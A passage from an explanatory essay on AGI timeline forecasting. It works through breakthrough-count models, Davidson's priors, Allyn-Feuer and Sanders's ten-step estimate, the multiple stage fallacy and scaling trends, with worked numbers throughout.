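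With three arrivals in 16 years, this gives an 80% chance that the true average gap is between 3 and 14.5 years. For two breakthroughs, the median wait rises from 8.4 years to about 10, and the 90th percentile rises from 19 years to 34. Most of the change comes from allowing for the possibility that the true rate is very low. A small part comes from the observed rate, since three arrivals in 16 years is slightly slower than one every five.

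Uncertainty about the rate also makes early dates more likely when many breakthroughs remain, because the true rate might be much higher than estimated. The chance of five breakthroughs within five years rises from 0.4% to 1%. The chance of two falls slightly, from 26% to 24%.

The result also depends on whether we add one imaginary arrival to the record, as Sevilla and Erdil recommend. They call it a "virtual success". Without some such addition, their method gives no sensible answer for events that have never happened. They add it in other cases too, for consistency, but warn that it makes forecasts aggressively early when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Adding one imaginary breakthrough to Alexander's three would lower the median wait for two more to about 7 years, and the 90th percentile from 34 years to 22.

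The choice would matter less if AI had a longer record of breakthroughs comparable to the transformer. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. Using the last three such earthquakes, their method gave 62% and Laplace's rule, applied month by month, gave 76%. Using the last fourteen, their method gave 56% and Laplace's rule, applied year by year, gave about 60%.

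### Searching for several at once

Researchers are working on planning without waiting for continual learning to be solved. So suppose instead that AGI needs five breakthroughs on five separate problems, that researchers work on all of them at once, and that each problem takes five years on average. AGI then arrives when they solve the last one.

With five searches under way at once, the first success takes one year on average. The next takes another 1.25 years because only four searches remain, and the last three take 1.67, 2.5 and 5 years. The total averages 11.4 years, compared with 25 if researchers had to find the five breakthroughs in order. Searching in parallel also raises the chance of finding all five within five years from 0.4% to 10%. For two breakthroughs, it cuts the average wait from 10 years to 7.5 and raises the chance of finding both within five years from 26% to 40%.

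This improvement assumes that the field makes breakthroughs five times as fast, at least at first. One breakthrough every five years was the rate for the whole field, but if each of five problems has its own five-year average, the field starts out making one breakthrough a year. If the field's total rate stays at one every five years, and researchers who solve one problem immediately move on to help with the others, the average for all five is 25 years again. If they don't move, and each problem gets only a fifth of the field's effort throughout, the average is 57 years.

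So parallel work brings AGI closer only if the field can do more research in total, or if it has spare capacity that it couldn't use on a single problem. The second condition seems plausible, because beyond some point, doubling the number of people working on continual learning would lead many of them to try the same things.

The searches may also influence one another. Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts describes a parallel model for whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. In the model, emulation arrives when the last of four requirements is met: enough computing power, a project able to pay for it, sufficiently detailed brain scans and enough neuroscience to interpret them. The model treats these as independent and gives a median date of 2064, but Epoch AI pointed out that rapid progress in scanning would probably speed up the neuroscience. When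 searches tend to go fast or slow together, the slowest usually finishes closer to the rest, so a model that ignores the connection overestimates the average wait.

AI research probably involves both sequential and parallel breakthroughs. Chain-of-thought training worked only after earlier ideas had produced strong language models, but better memory and better vision could come in either order. A forecaster who doesn't know how the missing pieces depend on one another can use the sequential and parallel calculations as rough limits, provided both assume the same total amount of research.

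### The time to build it

The Erlang distribution gives the date of the last discovery. A forecaster then has to add the scale-up lag, the time it takes to build a full-size system. If the lag is always two years, every percentile moves two years later. That hardly matters for a median of 23 years, but it matters a lot for near dates. AGI within five years would require the last discovery within three, so the chance falls from 63% to 45% if one breakthrough remains and from 26% to 12% if two remain. If the lag were five years, as it was between the transformer and ChatGPT, the chance of AGI within five years would be zero if any breakthroughs remained.

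If developers can scale up each breakthrough while they look for the next, only the last lag counts. But if they need a full-size version of one breakthrough to find the next, as seems to have been true of chain-of-thought training, the lag applies at each step. Five breakthroughs with a two-year lag each would then add ten years to the search time instead of two.

Some of this delay is already in the rate, because Alexander dated deep learning and training on human feedback by when they began to work at scale. But he dated the transformer by its invention, so a forecaster who uses his gaps should still add some lag.

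### An uncertain count

These calculations all assume that the count is known, which is their least realistic assumption. The remedy is to calculate a distribution of dates for each possible count, then average the distributions, weighting each by how likely its count is.

For example, a forecaster might give 50% to one remaining breakthrough, 30% to two and 20% to five, keeping the fixed rate of one every five years. The chance of AGI within five years is then 0.5 × 63% + 0.3 × 26% + 0.2 × 0.4%, or about 40%. The median wait is seven years and the 90th percentile is 25 years.

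Averaging the counts before converting them to dates makes both an early arrival and a very late one look less likely than they are. The average count here is 2.1, and a forecaster who rounded it to two would get a 26% chance within five years and a 90th percentile of 19 years. That leaves out the possibility that one breakthrough is enough, which accounts for almost all of the early chance, and the possibility that five are needed, which accounts for the late dates.

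If five years pass without human-level AI, a forecaster who knows only this should give the higher counts more weight, because they made the wait more likely. With a count of one, the chance of still waiting was 37%, so its weight shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.18. With a count of two, the chance was 74%, and the weight becomes 0.22. With a count of five, it was 99.6%, and the weight stays at about 0.20. Dividing each weight by the total gives 30% for one breakthrough, 37% for two and 33% for five.

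The forecast changes less than the weights do. The chance of AGI in the following five years falls from 40% to 37%, and the median further wait rises from seven years to 7.6. Some of the required breakthroughs may have arrived in the meantime, which partly offsets the shift towards higher counts.

In practice, a forecaster would also know whether researchers had found any breakthroughs. Finding one that doesn't produce AGI makes the forecast slightly longer than finding none, which may seem backwards. If researchers found none, the weights stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, because five years without a breakthrough were equally likely whether AGI needed one or five. The median is still seven years away, assuming the rate was right. If they found one and it didn't produce AGI, the count can't have been one. The forecaster now gives 60% to one remaining breakthrough and 40% to four, and the median wait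 is 7.7 years.

Something like this may have happened after reasoning models appeared. People who had thought one big idea was missing decided either that this was the idea, and AGI was now a matter of engineering, or that more than one had been missing. Both reactions are consistent with the arithmetic.

### Long waits as evidence

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, is based on this kind of updating. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and after that learned only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He treated each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success.

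Laplace's rule gives absurdly high probabilities here. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the rule implies that people at the Dartmouth conference should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore chose a much lower first-year chance, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on how often other ambitious technologies had succeeded.

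He also tested how 64 years without AGI should change the forecast of someone who was unsure of that first-year chance. If they began with equal weight on 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, their weights in 2020 would be 7%, 36% and 56%. With so little weight left on the most optimistic value, their chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 9.5% to 5.4%. But when he repeated the exercise with only the two lower values, the update changed the chance by less than a percentage point. He concluded that past failure is a good reason to distrust very optimistic forecasts but can't by itself justify very pessimistic ones. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have believed from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

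Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2025, the estimate fell to 4.6%, which is now the more relevant figure. Both look very low today, mainly because he left out evidence about what AI systems can do. He offered the estimate as a starting point for people to adjust, and a lot of relevant evidence has appeared since 2021.

Davidson also allowed for AGI being impossible, which is like giving some weight to an infinite count of remaining breakthroughs. If that weight starts at 20% and the first-year chance of AGI is 1 in 300, the weight rises only to 23% after 64 years without AGI. Any such weight caps the forecast, and in this case the chance of AGI by any date can't exceed 77%.

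John McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years also makes sense as a mixture, since it allowed for anything from one stroke of genius to a long series of discoveries. At an average of one discovery every five years, 100 discoveries would take about 500 years. If he had given equal weight to counts of 1, 10 and 100, the chance of AGI within five years would have been 21%, the chance of it taking more than 500 years 16%, and the median 48 years.

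Almost 54 years have passed since he wrote. Someone who knew nothing else would now give almost no weight to the count of one, 27% to the count of ten, and 73% to the count of 100. The abilities of current chatbots make that 73% hard to believe.

McCarthy's range doesn't prove that he was thinking of many steps, though. A single discovery with an average wait of 150 years would have a 93% chance of arriving between 5 and 500 years from now. One very rare breakthrough can therefore produce nearly the same range as an unknown number of ordinary ones, and McCarthy's notes mention both possibilities.

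### Alexander's nine years

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used Lindy's law instead of estimating a rate from a list. The law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted n years can be expected to last about n more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expected about nine more before another advance that size, with a 25% chance of one within three.

Both numbers come from the formula n/(n + t), which gives the chance that the wait lasts more than t further years. Setting this to one half gives t = n, so the median is nine years. Setting it to three quarters gives t = n/3, so the 25th percentile is three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, n is 16, so the median is 16 years and the 25th percentile is a little over five.

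One argument for the formula assumes that the present is not a special time. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between two breakthroughs, there is a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter. In that case, the nine years since the last breakthrough make up more than three quarters of the gap, so the gap is shorter than 12 years and fewer than three years remain.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized this argument, and *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* contains a serious objection to it. The argument is valid for somebody who doesn't know how old the gap is. Once people know that it began in 2017, they can no longer infer anything about its end from the idea that the present isn't special, and they have to rely on what they already believed about how long such gaps last.

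Sevilla and Erdil's method avoids this objection because it starts from an explicit belief about rates. With one arrival in n years, their formula (1 + t/n)^(−1) equals n/(n + t). So Alexander's calculation, which treats the transformer as the only evidence, is reasonable for someone who knows almost nothing about how often such advances come.

"Nine more years" could refer to the average wait or the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long the detectable signals of alien civilisations might last, states the law in terms of the average remaining life. If that average equals the present age, n, the chance of waiting more than t years is (n/(n + t))², and the median wait is much shorter than the average. In Alexander's version, very long waits are likely enough to make the average infinite, so nine years can only be the median.

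Davidson thinks the rule usually gives waits that are too short. In his example, someone who knew nothing about buildings might expect one that has stood for a month to stand for another month, but most buildings last far longer. He mostly used one virtual success but thinks half of one is also plausible, and using half would change the formula to the square root of n/(n + t).

| Assumption | 25th percentile | Median |
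|---|---|---|
| Average further wait is nine years | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Alexander's version | 3 years | 9 years |
| Half a virtual success | 7 years | 27 years |

Alexander's figures are a reasonable middle choice, but the table has a sevenfold range of medians from the same nine years of evidence.

The building problem also appears if the rule is applied just after a breakthrough. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the rule would have given a median wait of one year for the next advance of that size, and only an 11% chance that none would come by 2026. If chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't qualify, none did. The rule should do better now, because the nine years since the transformer are close to 80,000 Hours' estimate that fundamental advances come about once a decade. Even a forecaster with other information would therefore end up near Alexander's median.

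Alexander was answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. He replied that a 25% chance within three to five years is about as soon as people who think language models will be enough expect AGI. But he calculated the wait for one new paradigm, and some of the people he was answering may think AGI needs two.

If two breakthroughs remain, both waits depend on the same unknown rate, and the chance that both arrive within t years is (t/(n + t))². With n = 9, that chance would be 6% within three years, 25% within nine years (by 2035) and 50% within about 22 years (by 2048). If both had to be as big as deep learning, it would reach 25% at 16 years and 50% at 39.

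Alexander's comparison with people who expect language models to be enough therefore fails if two large advances are missing. Someone who believes two are missing could reasonably think AGI will probably come after 2045. His warning against putting AGI off to "some vague indefinite future" still has some force, since a 25% chance of AGI within nine years is not small.

The timing of the next large advance would change the forecast for the one after it. If the next advance came in three years, a forecaster would conclude that such advances are fairly common, and the median wait for another would be five years. If it took nine years, the median wait for another would be seven and a half years.

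### The inputs that matter most

The assumptions' effects are easiest to compare when only one changes at a time. The starting case is two breakthroughs, found in order at a rate of one every five years.

| Assumption changed | Median wait | 90th percentile | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 years | 19 years | 26% |
| One breakthrough needed | 3.5 years | 12 years | 63% |
| Five breakthroughs needed | 23.4 years | 40 years | 0.4% |
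| One arrives every 2 years | 3.4 years | 8 years | 71% |
| One arrives every 10 years | 17 years | 39 years | 9% |
| Rate estimated from three arrivals in 16 years | 10 years | 34 years | 24% |
| Two parallel searches of five years each | 6 years | 15 years | 40% |
| Two-year scale-up lag | 10.4 years | 21 years | 12% |
| Count uncertain (50% one, 30% two, 20% five) | 7 years | 25 years | 40% |

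The count and the rate affect the median most. The average wait is the count multiplied by the average gap, so multiplying either by five makes the average wait five times as long. But the count has a larger effect on the chance of an early date. Changing the gap from two years to ten lowers the chance within five years from 71% to 9%, while changing the count from one to five lowers it from 63% to almost zero.

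If a forecaster splits each large advance into three smaller ones, the count and the rate both triple, and the average date stays the same as long as the two refer to advances of the same size.

Only the breakthroughs that remain matter when turning a count into a date. Davidson tried dividing AGI into several independent goals, each with its own unknown chance of success, and adjusted the chances so that AGI within the first 100 years of research was equally likely whatever the number of goals. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 in the single-goal version, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% for one goal, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for 100. The 100-goal version gave the highest probability because it made early success almost impossible, which moved probability to later years. Davidson also didn't specify how many of the 100 goals researchers had already reached. If he had assumed that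 many were still unfinished in 2020, the probability would have been lower.

The chance of AGI within about five years depends most on the weight given to a count of zero. In April, Hassabis gave even odds that no big idea was missing. Suppose the other half is split evenly between one breakthrough and two. Assume also that present methods reach AGI within five years if they are enough, that transformer-sized advances come once a decade, and that there is no scale-up lag. AGI then has a 62% chance of arriving within five years, and 50 of those 62 points come from the case where no breakthrough is needed. If such advances came every five years instead, the chance would rise to 72%. If they still came once a decade but the weight on zero fell from 50% to 10%, the chance would drop to 32%.

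## Models that multiply the odds of several required steps

A forecaster can also turn missing steps into a probability without knowing how often breakthroughs arrive. Instead of asking how long the steps will take, as the Erlang calculation does, the forecaster picks a year, estimates the chance that each step will be finished by then, and multiplies the chances. Each estimate must assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. For three steps A, B and C:

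P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula is always true, so people who dispute these forecasts argue about whether every listed step is necessary, or whether the forecaster adjusted the chances of later steps enough to reflect success in the earlier ones. The method can also include obstacles that aren't breakthroughs, such as prices, factories and wars.

### Ten steps to 2043

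In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten required steps and got 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, and both expected AI to advance enormously. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

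The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require systems already deployed at scale. They capped the cost at $25 an hour, including training and any robot body. An AI as intelligent as people that wrote respected scientific papers would not count if it cost too much to run. Demis Hassabis's definition sets no cost limit, so his 2030 forecast could be right without proving theirs wrong.

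| Step to complete by 2043 | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
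| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

The algorithms step, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance, is the closest to a breakthrough count. They based that estimate on four tasks that should be far easier than AGI: walking, simulating a worm, driving and reading medical scans. Biologists have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but after a decade the OpenWorm project still couldn't make a simulated worm crawl or eat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 forecasts of self-driving cars, of which 27 had already proved too optimistic and four weren't yet due. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and seven years later there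 was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

On the hopeful side, researchers had invented the transformer within the first decade of training neural networks on graphics chips, and twenty years remained. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called 60% optimistic and found it hard to justify anything near 80%. They did not know what was missing, or whether it was "a single major thing", so their 60% covers every possible number of missing breakthroughs. For comparison, if two breakthroughs had to be found one after the other, and each took a decade on average, the chance of finding both within twenty years would be 59%.

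The 40% probability for fast learning is based on how people acquire skills. A cook improves with each soufflé, and faster chips would not shorten the baking time for an AI cook. People need 20 to 30 years of such practice to become chemists or lawyers. An AI that learned as people do, and arrived shortly before 2043, would not be ready for those jobs until about 2073. To avoid that delay, developers would have to replace most of the practice with simulations, huge sets of recordings of people at work, or many copies that learn in parallel and share the results.

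The lowest figure, 16%, comes from computing costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that human-level AGI on 2023 hardware might cost about $1 million an hour. That cost had to fall by about five factors of ten. They expected better hardware to provide at most two of these, so software would have to provide the other three by using about a thousand times less computing power than the brain. They were 80% confident that AGI's computing needs would fall within four factors of ten of the brain's, in either direction. A bell curve fitted to that range gives a 17% chance that AGI would need at least a thousand times less than the brain, close to their figure.

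The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. If the true figure is ten times lower, the same rough calculation gives 26%, and if it is a hundred times lower, 37%.

### Where critics disagreed

In the online discussion of the paper, critics objected most strongly to treating each item as a separate requirement. Suppose a project succeeds if the sum of five independent quantities is above average, which has a 50% chance of happening. Someone who required each quantity to be above average would multiply the five 50% chances and get about 3%. That estimate is too low because a surplus in one quantity can make up for a shortfall in another.

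AI development has several such trade-offs. Very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for new chip factories. A very capable AI could do useful physical work with mediocre robots, while a weaker one would need superb robots. Sanders replied that the paper's figures were conditional, and that the estimate for chip production already averaged over a wide range of possible needs. That partly addresses the problem, but a list of ten hurdles still leaves out the possibility that an unexpectedly good result on one makes another unnecessary.

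The critics also thought the list included the ways an event could delay AGI but left out the ways it could speed it up. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of advanced chips, or it might make governments spend far more on AI. One critic thought there was about a 20% chance that an invasion would make AGI by 2043 more likely. Sanders pointed out that the 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace, and that most wars wouldn't cause such a delay.

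On learning, critics noted that developers already train thousands of copies in parallel, and that people pick up an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours because they have learned so much else. Sanders agreed with most of this but thought the real world would still limit the pace. Self-driving companies had computing power to spare and still spent billions on test fleets because their simulations weren't good enough. He also noted that hardly anyone hires people to operate robots remotely, though plenty around the world would do it for a dollar an hour, which suggests that the robots' bodies are inadequate and not just their software.

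### The ten steps in late 2026

More than three of the twenty years have passed, and the algorithm step now looks more likely than the 60% Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave it. They stressed how unreliable GPT-4 was, but models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. The step is still not certain, because AI lacks continual learning and many people still work as drivers and radiologists.

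Progress on fast learning has been uneven. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems in parallel because a computer checks the answers, which largely removes the wait for feedback. They have no equally quick and easy way to check whether an AI has taught a child to swim or managed a difficult employee.

The cost estimate has fared worst. Models complete long software tasks for a tiny fraction of $1 million an hour. This suggests that comparing a model's needs with a detailed simulation of the brain's activity overstates the cost of much intellectual work, though it doesn't directly refute Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who were estimating the cost of a system that could do nearly everything. Chip production has also started strongly, with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Cheap, capable robots remain a long way from mass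 use. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since 2023, but one still could in the remaining sixteen years.

Suppose a forecaster now gave 80% to algorithms, 60% to fast learning, 40% to cost, 60% to robots and 70% to chips and power, and left the other five figures unchanged. These numbers are invented, but each is at least as high as the original. The product of all ten would be 3%, almost eight times the 2023 result but still well below the judges' range.

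The choice of endpoint makes an even larger difference. If the endpoint is AI that does only cognitive work, at any price, the steps on cost, robots and mass production no longer apply, and the model gives 9% with the 2023 figures and 18% with the revised ones. A low estimate from this model is therefore weak evidence of how many breakthroughs remain, since most of the reduction comes from requirements unrelated to ideas.

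### Steps that share a cause

If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 11%. Suppose instead that every step's chance depends on how hard AI research turns out to be. In half of possible futures it is easy and each step has a 95% chance, and in the other half it is hard and each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but all ten now succeed in 60% of the easy futures and 1% of the hard ones, or 31% of all futures.

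The chain formula gives the same 31% if the forecaster uses the right conditional chances. The first step has an 80% chance. Its success is evidence that research is easy, so the second step has an 83% chance and the third 85%. After nine successes, the forecaster is almost sure that research is easy and should give the tenth step 94%. Someone who writes 80% ten times and notes that every figure is conditional has still failed to account for the earlier successes.

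In the most extreme case, one factor decides everything and the ten steps succeed or fail together. The answer is then 80%. The same ten estimates can therefore support anything from 11% to 80%, depending on how closely the steps are connected, and people rarely state that when they list steps. (Steps could also work against one another, for example by competing for the same money, and the answer would then be lower than 11%.)

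Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider connections between the steps. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world. They also thought such a world would be more likely to suffer wars and strict regulation, because governments would feel threatened. But in the discussion, Sanders thought he and his main critic disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. Faster research could improve algorithms, chips and robots together, and finishing early would leave time to recover from a war or depression. He acknowledged that the paper's figures would seem too low and too independent to somebody who expected this.

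### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied a 74% chance, and Trump won the nomination.

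Yudkowsky used this case in a 2016 post to describe what he calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies these into a very small one. He said three errors usually produce it. Forecasters fail to condition the later stages on the earlier ones, and even those who try change their minds much less than they would if they had seen the earlier stages succeed. They overlook alternative routes that would make a stage unnecessary. They are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so adding stages pushes the answer towards zero.

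The markets' 74% required roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Yudkowsky thought such figures would have sounded overconfident from an individual forecaster. Careful people have learned from psychologists to distrust their own 90% estimates, and they are the most likely to multiply a string of cautious 60% and 70% estimates.

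His other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned each chance on the earlier ones, and that he knew of only one plausible route from freezing to revival. Each step on that route was necessary. For instance, the organisation storing the body must stay in business, because a body that thaws is lost.

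Businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something. They estimate the share who pass each stage and multiply, which works much better than guessing the total. In a Facebook discussion that Kaufman started, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time. But businesses can measure how many people pass each stage, and tournament questions resolve quickly enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. AGI forecasts can't be checked in these ways, because nobody has seen an AGI project pass or fail.

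Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine the later steps as though the early ones had already happened. In the first version of his model, he also listed so many kinds of "other" failure that they added up to 75%, which he later corrected. His figures gave about a 3% chance that a patient would be frozen well and stay frozen, but he may have missed a connection that a commenter on Yudkowsky's post described. If a patient did stay well frozen, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival much more likely.

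The blogger Bentham's Bulldog recently multiplied five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and said that he had conditioned each stage on the others. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, answered that saying so isn't enough. He noted that humanity can survive a century of superintelligence only by surviving each year of it. Giving each year a 99% chance of survival seems modest, but it implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century. Cautious-sounding numbers can therefore also make an event look very likely, if the forecaster multiplies the odds of avoiding it in each period. Listing many separate routes to an outcome and giving each a small chance can have a similar effect, an error that a forum post on disjunctive arguments treats as the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse.

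Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends never using the method and calls it "a doomed methodology" on the Alignment Forum's page *multiple stage fallacy*. Listing steps can reveal an overlooked requirement, and if AGI needs both continual learning and a better way to plan, it can't be more likely than the less likely of the two. The errors he describes are good reasons to keep the list short and to check whether the project could succeed without each step.

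### Davidson's yearly trials

Tom Davidson's 2021 model also multiplies a long series of probabilities, each the chance that nobody builds AGI in a given year. Every year's failure is necessary by definition, since AGI can be absent in 2036 only if nobody built it in any earlier year. The probabilities all depend on how hard AGI is to build, which is unknown, and Davidson accounted for this by lowering the yearly chance of building it after each failure.

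In his basic version, if the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in D, then after n failed years the chance in the next year is 1 in (D + n). His preferred starting point was 1 in 300 in 1956, which falls to 1 in 364 after 64 years. Multiplying the chances of failure for each year from 2021 to 2036 gives a 95.8% chance of no AGI in that period, and so a 4.2% chance of AGI.

Someone who began with an optimistic yearly chance of 1 in 10 and never lowered it after failed years would give AGI an 81% chance of arriving in those sixteen years. If they did lower it after each failed year, the yearly chance would fall to 1 in 74 by 2021 and the sixteen-year chance to 18%.

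Davidson based the first-year chance on the record of other ambitious technologies. He was less sure of it than of any other input, and it affected the answer most. Starting at 50%, as Laplace's rule does, would have given a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson also made a version in which each trial is a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, and another in which it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large number of trials. Counting research gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and counting computing power gave 15%. He gave these two versions and the yearly one equal initial weight, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8%.

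Davidson's range was 1% to 18%. The low end assumes a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, ignores computing power and gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The high end assumes 1 in 100 and mostly counts from 2000, which leaves far fewer past failures to lower the estimate. Even the basic calendar-year version gives AGI about a 6% chance by 2043, about fifteen times the figure from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Like theirs, Davidson's AGI must cost no more than a person, but it doesn't need a robot body, and he gave no separate weight to wars or chip factories.

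In 2022, Epoch AI concluded from the model that AGI this century was at least plausible. According to its summary, Davidson thought the model's strengths included showing how much past failure should change a forecast and expressing deep uncertainty about AGI. One weakness he saw was that its near-term forecasts were too high, because it ignored how far the systems of the time were from AGI. The same omission now makes those forecasts look too low. Another weakness Davidson saw was that small changes in the definition of AGI hardly affect the results. A forecaster therefore can't use the model to work out how much later a more demanding kind of AGI would arrive, which is the main use of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list.

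Davidson's versions with several goals, all given the same chance of AGI within the first century, change the result only modestly. Requiring ten steps in strict order made AGI very unlikely in the early decades, and the yearly chance of AGI exceeded the single-goal version's only after about fifty years. By 2020 the versions agreed to within a factor of about two, because the model allowed for the possibility that only one step remained.

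Specifying how many steps remain changes the answer a great deal. His two-goal version, in which each goal had about a 1 in 100 chance of being reached in the first year, gives a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036. That chance rises to 8.9% if researchers had reached one goal by 2020, and falls to 0.8% if they had reached neither.

The gap is that wide partly because Davidson treated the goals as independent, so that finishing one quickly is no sign that the other will be easy. He called this assumption fairly unrealistic. If the two goals were equally hard for reasons nobody yet knew, success on one would raise the odds of the other, and the 0.8% would be higher, though still lower than the chance of finishing either goal alone.

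## Whether scaling or automated research can stand in for new ideas

A breakthrough count can give the wrong date for AGI if known methods get there without the ideas that seemed to be missing, or if AI systems find those ideas much faster than people would have.

### The argument that known methods are enough

80,000 Hours traces recent progress to four drivers. Developers train larger base models, teach them to reason, let them think longer about each question, and give them memory and tools so they can work as agents. 80,000 Hours expects all four to continue until at least 2028, and none of them requires a new idea.

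Models can do more with an existing method when they think for longer. GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute, and o1 for the equivalent of about an hour. OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to reach their claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward each. 80,000 Hours equates that to over a thousand years of human thought.

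Training models to reason also produces new training data. A model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, a program picks out the correct solutions, and developers train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems, which gives developers better data for training the one after it.

An ability can also seem missing when it is only unreliable. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Someone who watched the model fail most of its attempts at 90% might conclude that it couldn't plan, when it only needed to make fewer mistakes.

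Sceptics have often made this kind of mistake. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently. Optimists have been too cautious as well. The 80,000 Hours writer predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. Models reached that level in September 2026. But these examples are all limitations that were overcome, and continual learning has been on the lists for years without being solved.

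80,000 Hours gets a date by extending METR's measurements of task length. The best models can now complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability, and that length has been doubling every four months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is nearly six doublings away, so at that rate models would reach month-long tasks around August 2028 and year-long tasks in late 2029. If the doubling time returned to seven months, as it was before 2024, those dates would be early 2030 and early 2032.

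The difference matters because the inputs may not keep growing this fast for that long. 80,000 Hours thinks that from about 2029 the world's chip production might grow by only 20% a year, since one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. With better chip designs, computing power for AI would grow about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if growth in research staff also slowed. So the argument supports a date around 2030 only if the fast pace holds until then.

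The trend may not continue at its recent pace. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI might automate its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group, suggested that the trend had steepened in 2024 because developers were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reasoning training. That amount could grow much faster than the total used in training because it started from almost nothing, but it can't keep doing so now that it makes up most of the total. Kokotajlo expected the trend to slow from about the end of 2025. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still put the doubling time at four months.

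According to the 80,000 Hours article, the best objection concerns work with no clear right answer. Developers can reward a model for finding a proof because a computer can check it, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy or a decision about which product to build. The training data also contains few good examples of such work. AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics and programming but remain a tool in most other jobs.

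The evidence against this objection is weaker than the evidence from mathematics. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without special training in it. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's analysis was "all garbage" after the first few sentences. In May he said agents were doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance took weeks or months to do. Judging a strategy is also easier than devising one, so developers can use AI to grade answers. However, a grader with poor judgement would pass its mistakes on to the next model.

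The author puts a rough 40% chance on AI with transformative effects arriving in the next few years, 30% on the early or mid-2030s, and 30% on everything else. He adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day."

### What researchers said about scaling

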